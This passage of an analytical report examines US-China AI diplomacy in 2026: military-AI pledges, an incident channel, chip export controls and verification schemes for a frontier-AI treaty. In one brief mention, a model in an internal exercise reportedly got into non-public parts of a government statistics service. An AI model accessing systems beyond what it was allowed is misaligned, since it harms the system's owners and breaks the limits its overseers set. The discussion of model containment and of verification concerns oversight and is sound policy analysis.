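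Bessent revealed the latest understanding in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in full.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

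Both governments have published statements on the first three items in the table below. The fourth rests on Bessent's account.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** (November 2024) | Humans should control the decision to use them. | The same. | How far software may shape the decision |
| **Dialogue** (September 2026) | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence"; meet again by November. | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI; next round in November. | Agenda and rank of the delegates |
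| **Incident channel** (September 2026) | For "super intelligence" incidents. | For AI-related incidents. | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| **Military action** (November 2026) | Humans always involved; no major operation launched without one (Bessent). | AI must always remain under human control (Xi); nothing about military use. | "Involved" and "major" |

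The US and Chinese statements from September match closely except in vocabulary. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese announcement came out within hours and used "artificial intelligence" throughout its English version (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). The difference has no practical importance, but the wording was the only part of the September deal that an outsider could check.

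The November accounts differ in substance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it stays under human control. It doesn't report an agreement or mention armed forces. In 2024 the Chinese government published the sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi had agreed with Biden, so the omission is probably meaningful. Xi may have agreed with a remark of Trump's without regarding it as a commitment, or he may have made a commitment that he preferred not to publicize.

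Bessent also gave more than one version of the rule, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A few sentences later he said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would be a drastic restriction unless switching on a weapon counts as human involvement. Warships already carry guns that, once switched on, detect and fire at incoming missiles without a separate order for each shot, because a sailor would be too slow. If each shot needed human involvement, both navies would have to change how they defend their ships. The last version is the easiest to reconcile with existing practice, since governments do not currently leave the decision to start a war to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding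 would work.

Both governments' statements include the incident channel, but it is no better defined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a plausible test case. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, the American government might have seen the event as a company's embarrassing mistake and the Chinese government might have seen it as espionage. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes summarises, warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

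### Pledges by other states

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

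An institutionalist would not be surprised that cooperation started with a small group, but this one lacks the two states that matter most and includes American companies whose government stayed out. Theories that treat the state as a single actor do not account for companies that join without their government, although a company's promise to test its models may restrict frontier AI more than a promise by a government whose country builds no frontier AI.

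The United States also signed an AI declaration in mid-November with nine other countries, not including China. Asked about it on 16 November, Mao Ning said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles. The two governments also want different forums. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue the same month but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China can expect support at the United Nations from many developing countries, while the United States has more influence in a small group of allies. Offensive realists would expect each power to prefer the forum where it is stronger.

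Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to get both into one agreement. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal has no text yet. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but the United States, its chair in 2026, has asked it not to govern AI. Independent checks would probably meet the most resistance, because only they would give outsiders access.

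The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, for more than a decade under a 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons. Since 2023 a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. Its task leaves open whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the result, as in the talks on biological weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

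Most governments say they want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further talks, with the United States in favour. When its disarmament committee voted on a similar resolution in November 2025, the United States joined Russia among the five opponents. China has said that it supports a ban, but in 2018 it proposed a definition so narrow that a ban would cover almost nothing. The definition included only lethal weapons that act without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour by learning, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off.

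### Promises that cost little

A realist can make much the same argument about every promise so far. Nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer weighs the software's recommendation or simply approves it, so *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier calculation, is close to zero. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever *G*, the gain from it, is above zero, so a promise of this kind lasts only as long as neither side wants to break it.

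There is fairly good evidence that neither country wants to give up dangerous uses of frontier AI that also have military or intelligence value. Werbach's examples include finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, recruiting agents with highly persuasive AI and disrupting the enemy's own AI systems. He thinks neither country is likely to give these up, and neither has offered to. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the presidents met. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the May summit, concluded that strategic competition "remains unchanged".

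Each side can also treat the other's interest in talks as weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for a summit on AI because it feared losing its lead. Bessent thought that China's chipmakers were probably many years behind. Governments with such views have little reason to offer concessions, since each expects to do better by waiting.

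A suspicious government would also worry about deliberate false alerts. A state that had attacked its rival's networks could use the incident channel to blame a runaway model. Suppose that a serious intrusion is as likely to be an accident as an attack, and that states report every accident. If attackers always send a false alert too, the chance that a reported intrusion was an accident stays at 50 per cent. If they do so only one time in five, the chance rises to 83 per cent. The value of being believed next time would keep attackers from lying more often, but only if they expected to use the channel again.

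The difficulty for offensive realists is that vague pledges like these fit the other two theories as well.

### Fear of an accidental war

Defensive realists would agree that the promises rest on self-interest, but would add that the interest is shared and serious. Werbach compares this shared interest with the Cold War, when both superpowers wanted to avoid a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A state that takes such judgements away from people endangers itself as well as its rival.

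*G* can therefore be negative. Suppose a state gains 5 from letting software decide on a launch, because its missiles could leave before an enemy destroyed them, and would lose 10,000 in an accidental nuclear war. It benefits from handing over the decision only if doing so raises the chance of such a war by less than 1 in 2,000. No government could be confident of that, so the promise made in Lima needs no inspectors.

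But the result depends on the added risk and the value of speed, and both can change. If software becomes much more reliable, or leaders come to believe that it has, the added risk could fall below one in 2,000. If a state suspects that its rival has already automated its own launch decisions, it may value speed at 50 instead of 5 and accept a risk of up to one in 200. Either change would give a government a reason to break the promise even if it had not become more aggressive. The two states are in a Stag Hunt, where doubt about the other side can ruin cooperation, and these agreements do nothing to reduce that doubt.

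Conventional forces are a harder case for restraint, because speed matters more and a mistake does less harm. A drone that loses its radio link has to choose its own target or abort. This may be why the understanding Bessent described applies to "major" actions. A defensive realist would expect restraint to be firmest on nuclear launch and weaker where an accident would do less harm, and the promises so far roughly fit that pattern.

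If fear of accidents were the main motive, though, one would expect the governments to have started with easy steps that reveal no secrets, such as agreeing on what counts as an incident and naming the office that answers calls. Two months after announcing the channel, they had published neither a definition nor a contact office. Officials may have settled these details in private, or the leaders may have wanted an announcement more than a working system.

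### A habit of talking

Institutionalists put more weight on the meetings than on the texts. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and were due to meet again in Miami in December. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

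Moving AI to the trade negotiators may help. Diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 talks, while a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the trade teams as a relatively frequent and stable channel. Trade negotiators could also link the two issues, so that a government that broke a promise about AI might lose a tariff cut, which would raise *L*, the loss from being caught. But a quarrel over tariffs could then stop the talks on AI. Trade officials also have no authority over missiles, so the subjects that most need discussion may be outside their competence.

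The best precedent for the new channel is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, a comparison Berkowitz says some people have made. The superpowers set up the line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidental or unauthorised launches, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on missiles. Each agreement may have made the next easier, or the same fear of war may have produced all of them and the line itself may have contributed little.

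The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. China cancelled or suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has tended to treat communication as a concession it can withdraw, whereas the United States has wanted lines that stay open in a crisis. A channel for AI incidents would be most useful in the kind of crisis in which China has cut off contact.

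The AI talks also had a gap of twenty-eight months between the Geneva meeting and the next round, which took place only after a different US administration and different officials had taken over. Kratsios's statement is also awkward for institutionalists, who expect modest arrangements to grow. The United States has said publicly that it will not let this one grow into anything like an authority.

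### Miami and after

The two presidents' fourth meeting of the year is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably dominate because they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce. Even a small result on AI would be informative.

A date for the next round, a named office at each end of the channel and a shared definition of an incident would be early evidence for the institutionalist case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could hinder even that. Stronger evidence would come later, if one government used the channel to report an embarrassing failure or if the meetings continued through a dispute over Taiwan. If another year passed without a shared definition, the institutionalist case would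 look weak, because the reasons for having one already exist.

A defensive realist would look for a written text on the most dangerous uses. The two presidents could issue a joint sentence on military AI to replace Bessent's account, and extend the Lima pledge to the warning systems that inform a launch decision. The United States could agree to that extension without changing its policy, and Washington would learn something about Chinese plans from a refusal. The theory would be hard to defend if either government began to automate launch decisions while its own officials considered the systems unreliable and saw no sign that the rival was doing the same.

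Offensive realists predict that the promises will stay vague and that the first one to restrict a useful weapon will be reinterpreted or forgotten, as happened to the missile regime's rule on drones. A joint communiqué in Miami would be consistent with that prediction. A harder case for them would be the United States, while still ahead, accepting a definition of human involvement that ruled out a system its own armed forces planned to buy.

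## Export controls on AI chips and models

While the United States and China were exchanging promises about AI in 2026, each was also restricting the other's access to technology. The United States refuses to sell China its best AI chips, and China has proposed requiring licenses to export some of its AI technology. The American policy is an ongoing test of how much relative gains matter, because American companies lose sales so that their country can keep a lead.

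Grieco's formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), shows why a government might sell some chips and withhold others. Suppose that selling an older chip is worth 10 to the United States (*V*) and 25 to China (*W*), and that selling the best one is worth 12 and 60. With *k* at 0.5, Washington values the first sale at 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and the second at 12 − 24 = −12. US policy in 2026 roughly followed this pattern. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, could apply to sell China its second-tier chip, the H200, but nothing better. But a government that feared Chinese cyberattacks would also withhold the best chips, and an institutionalist would count that fear in *V*, so the policy doesn't prove that Washington was thinking about relative gains.

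Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made an absolute-gains argument. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

### Licensed sales and missing orders

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. In January 2025, the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up tiers of licensing for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU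 Remote Access* (2026). Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Donald Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026 and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Offensive realists would find it hard to explain why a great power would let its main rival buy computing power in return for tax revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

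Far fewer chips than that arrived. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August China let in the first chips under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by November, and some 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim head, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and, without giving a reason, that it was no longer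 shipping any.

AsiaOne reported that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips. His account is incomplete, because the stock in Hong Kong suggests that Chinese companies wanted to buy but their government would not let the chips in.

Grieco's formula predicts that China would buy the H200, but Beijing refused. If the chip is worth 25 to China and 10 to the United States, the sale is worth 25 + 15*k* to China, so the more Beijing cared about relative gains, the more eagerly it should have bought. Beijing was evidently weighing its dependence on a supplier that could stop deliveries at any time, which the formula leaves out. It may also have wanted to keep customers for Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative. Mearsheimer's premise that a state must provide for its own survival explains the refusal better than any calculation of who gains more from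 the sale.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published rules against this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

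"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip of the previous generation, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. It could use them to answer users' questions, which separate computers can handle, but not to train a frontier model, which needs many thousands of chips working together.

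The Bureau exempted recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shops and social media show their users, because it does not consider them a security threat. The rules also require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. They formally abolish most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights, so American controls now apply almost entirely to chips.

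The immediate reason for the rules was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had acted late, and that Trump suggested Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

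The government was divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of the Bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Bureau's press release on the November rules, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes them to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A theory that treats the state as a single actor can describe either the sales or the restrictions, but not different officials pushing for each in the same months.

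### How far the allies have joined

The United States could begin alone because almost every advanced chip depends on American technology, and Washington claims authority over foreign products made with it. For chipmaking equipment it needed the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that nobody else can replace. Both countries reluctantly adopted their own equipment controls in 2023. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay hostile to the controls, notes that both still resisted American demands to limit how buyers use the equipment and what their own citizens may do for Chinese firms. Tang reports that some US senators now want a law to compel the two countries to match American restrictions.

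Singapore and Malaysia have helped enforce the controls without adopting them. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether companies re-exported chips from there. The new American rules nevertheless list both countries as diversion risks. The Bureau also threatens to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to tighten licensing of their chip purchases.

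The chip controls rest on American law and pressure. Unlike the missile regime, they have no shared list and no consultations about refused sales. An institutionalist can reply that shared lists matter most when several countries could fill an order. Almost nobody outside the American supply chain can supply the best AI chips, but three countries lead in chipmaking equipment, and allies have coordinated there. Still, the threat of a law against two allies suggests that Washington is not satisfied with the coordination.

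### The gap in numbers

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. The measure ignores memory and software, so it overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. The group expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong, which Beijing was prepared to do without, had more than seven times Horinger's current estimated capacity.

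Huawei is far behind Nvidia in production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which gives it a lead of roughly 200 to 1 in total computing power. By 2028 Chinese memory production should cut Nvidia's advantage in memory to 11 times, but its better chips will raise its advantage in computing per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving a lead of about 100 to 1. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its business would grow enormously, but it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, too little to threaten the American lead.

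Weak software also holds back Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Developers can still do a good deal with domestic chips, though. The delivery company Meituan says it used 50,000 of them to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

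These figures measure a gap, but not how much of it the controls caused. Huawei would have trailed Nvidia anyway, though probably by less if it could have bought the best foreign equipment. Since the summer of 2026, part of China's shortage has also been Beijing's own choice. The American lead in chips has not produced a comparable lead in models. The Cairo Review treats the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 as proof that the controls were failing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, replied in effect that DeepSeek might be a closer competitor if it had unlimited chips. Both can be right if the controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

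Rented computing power is the largest unknown. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use American chips unless data centres must identify their customers. The November rules require this, so they may produce the first good figures.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI and the others in solar power and biomedicine. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the proposed bans the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces or critical infrastructure. The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but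 exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once. Most of the details in the right-hand column below come from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

| | US rules, November 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Advanced chips | Technology for models, agents, computing clusters and chip design |
| **Remote use** | Needs a licence above about 760 H100s | Free through websites, apps and programming interfaces |
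| **Exemptions** | Recommender systems; for the five listed countries, buyers with US headquarters | Technology already public through open-source releases or papers |
| **Easier terms** | Case-by-case review of licences | Simplified licences for open-source exports and for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| **Stated danger** | Weapons, espionage, cyberattacks, disinformation | Threats to national security, including AI that writes malicious software |

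The draft does not look much like retaliation. Officials had been discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Z.AI since at least July. The draft did come three weeks after Xi's state visit to Washington, and Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said it showed how fragile the trade truce was (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country. Such denials are easy to make, but the exemptions support this one, since they spare most of what Chinese AI companies sell abroad. When China did retaliate against the chip controls, it cut off critical minerals and rare earths, which hurt foreign manufacturers quickly.

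The draft is not much of a step towards shared rules either. The two sets of controls hardly overlap, and the United States dropped its category for model weights a month after China proposed to control the technology behind models. The two governments also treat remote use differently. The United States regards renting chips as a kind of export because it gives a rival an input, while China leaves the use of models over the internet alone because that is how its companies earn money abroad. A common list might begin with AI that helps hackers, which worries both governments.

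China's export controls are best described as an imitation of American ones. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times say that China used to import technology and now exports it too, so it must prevent its core technology from leaking out. The United States has reasoned this way for decades. Trivium China, a research firm, sees both governments restricting the spread of Chinese open-source models, with Beijing limiting how far they can travel and Washington limiting their entry.

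### What the theories expect next

Offensive realists should expect more tightening and more evasion. Washington would add countries to the diversion list, lower the threshold for renting and let the H200 licences lapse, while smugglers and shell companies moved to places it had not yet listed. As Chinese models improved, Beijing would narrow the exemption for open-source releases. The record since 2022 broadly fits these predictions, with the H200 sales as the main exception. Offensive realism would be hard to defend if the United States began to sell China its best chips while China was catching up. Evasion is weak evidence for the theory, because any ban that is profitable to break attracts smugglers.

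Defensive realists worry about how China sees the controls. Chips have both civilian and military uses, so a measure that the United States describes as keeping weapons from a rival can look like an attempt to keep the rival poor. China's foreign ministry called the November rules "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The exemption for recommender systems is meant to separate harmless uses from threatening ones, as Jervis would advise, but it does not cover a medical model that needs thousands of rented chips.

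The H200 episode is a partial test of this view. If American hostility were driving China's effort to replace foreign chips, that effort should have slowed when Washington eased the controls in January 2026, but it did not. A defensive realist can answer that Beijing had already learned from three years of controls not to rely on American supplies. A fair test would require easing the controls for several years, which neither Congress nor the White House is likely to do.

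Institutionalists expect pressure for common control lists among suppliers, since exporters who obey strict rules lose orders to those who don't. The Dutch and Japanese cases show this pressure, but it has not yet produced an institution. The existing body for dual-use exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so it is unlikely to adopt a list aimed at China. A new arrangement among the chip and equipment makers, with shared definitions and notice of refused sales, would support the theory. If Washington still relied on threats several years from now and its allies still complied, institutionalists would have to admit that American power alone explained the cooperation.

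### Bargaining power or lost trust

Some supporters of the controls see them as a route to an agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped in a 2024 essay that isolating adversaries would eventually leave them better off accepting "the same bargain as the rest of the world". The earlier comparison between a treaty and a race can illustrate this. Suppose both governments have a *k* of 1, a treaty is worth 3 to each, and neither expects to gain from a race, so both prefer the treaty. Now suppose chip controls lead both to expect the United States to gain 4 from a race and China to lose 2. The race is then worth 4 + 6 = 10 to the United States and −2 − 6 = −8 to China, so China still prefers the treaty but the United States now prefers the race.

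China would now sign the equal treaty, but the United States would not. A treaty worth 7 to the United States and 2 to China would satisfy both, since the United States would value it at 12 and China at −3. The controls have let Washington demand better terms, but they have not made an agreement more likely, and they have ruled out the most obvious one, an equal treaty. Supporters of the controls have to assume that a government with a growing lead would still want to trade it away.

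If Washington wants to trade away its chip controls, it has reason to do so soon. Huawei plans to make up for its weaker chips by stacking circuits vertically, but this will not appear in a product until 2030, according to Epoch AI, and the American advantage in memory is already shrinking. The offer must also be credible and something China wants. Beijing has shown that it can do without H200s. The United States has changed which chips China may buy several times since the start of 2025, and some senators want Congress to review each licence, so Chinese negotiators would question whether a promise to lift the controls would survive the next election.

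Export controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from making promises that require little of them. On 17 November China's commerce ministry said the new US restrictions on remote access to advanced chips departed from the two leaders' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Two days later the presidents met anyway and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Cairo Review therefore goes too far in arguing that American policy has blocked progress on international rules for safe AI, on the grounds that no such rules can work without China.

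Export controls may do more harm to an agreement that has to be checked. A verified limit on AI would require outsiders to count chips, and a government whose companies rely on smuggled or rented chips has a reason to prevent that. Licensed sales leave records of who bought what. The essay's gravest warning is about Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were about to build a decisive AI system with chips it could not buy, it might move against the island sooner. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how likely that is, but Glaser's insecure state would reason this way, and the controls would have added to its fear.

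## A verified limit on frontier AI

Neither the promises that the United States and China have exchanged nor their export controls limit what either country may build at home. Several research groups have drafted agreements that would. The most detailed is Plan A, published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group wants governments to delay until 2040 the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments do nothing.

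### An agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035

In the scenario, alarming AI releases in the late 2020s convince Washington that it has lost control of events, but it cannot slow its own companies without letting China catch up. It proposes a joint regime, and China accepts in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the mechanics. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They find existing chips by looking for very large data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. They then move the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other side may audit. According to the scenario, these steps would account for an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

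Under this regime, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train their models in the audited data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time. In 2035 the countries stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. For the next five years they use these systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe. The systems stay in guarded buildings with data connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

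The plan ends the pause in 2040 on the expectation that the treaty will not last. New START has lapsed, and the nuclear agreement with Iran survived only about two years. The plan also assumes that each side has hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips and is training military AI on them, and it calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms will improve until a university's computers can train a dangerous model, after which inspectors could no longer find every project. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that when a permanent pause collapsed, the race might resume in worse political conditions.

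China has reason to sign partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This is the problem of relative gains again. The scenario avoids it by assuming that American leaders make only good decisions while every other country pursues its own interests. It can therefore show how a treaty might work if the leading power wanted one, but it gives little evidence on whether that power would.

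An earlier draft treaty has the same difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that postpones superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and adds restrictions in stages. It concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), recorded in late July, Kokotajlo departed from Plan A's order of events. He preferred that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

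### What inspectors could check

Compute is a good target for inspectors because few companies have large amounts of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. But a chip is harder to police than a nerve-gas shell, because the same chip can be used to train a banned model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

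Finding the chips is the easier task. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could report their own location by measuring how long messages take to reach servers around the world. Governments would then not need to visit, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

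Showing what the chips are doing is harder. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors can confirm 97 per cent of them. That leaves 2.2 million unexplained hours a month. If a banned run takes 5 million, it could fit within three months' unexplained hours but not one month's. The accounts must therefore cover long periods, or inspectors must confirm a larger share of the hours.

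Inspectors could confirm the register by repeating some of the jobs on computers that both governments trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network record what passes between chips. The operator commits to the records before anyone chooses which to examine, and isolated computers then test a random sample. If 1 per cent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The sampling would not detect a job that the operator kept off the record altogether.

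Another approach is to make violations impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer questions need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve customers but would be little use in a large training run. The method needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, so it largely avoids the transparency-security trade-off.

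*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The table also includes simple chip counting.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips on site** | Where declared chips are | Could start now | Needs access to data centres |
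| **Security features inside chips** | What each chip has run | Unsolved technical problems | Governments may not trust the chip's maker |
| **Taps on the links between chips** | Whether traffic matches declared jobs | Needs design and testing | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Whether declared jobs account for all the computing done | Unsolved technical problems | Probably needs computers that both sides trust |
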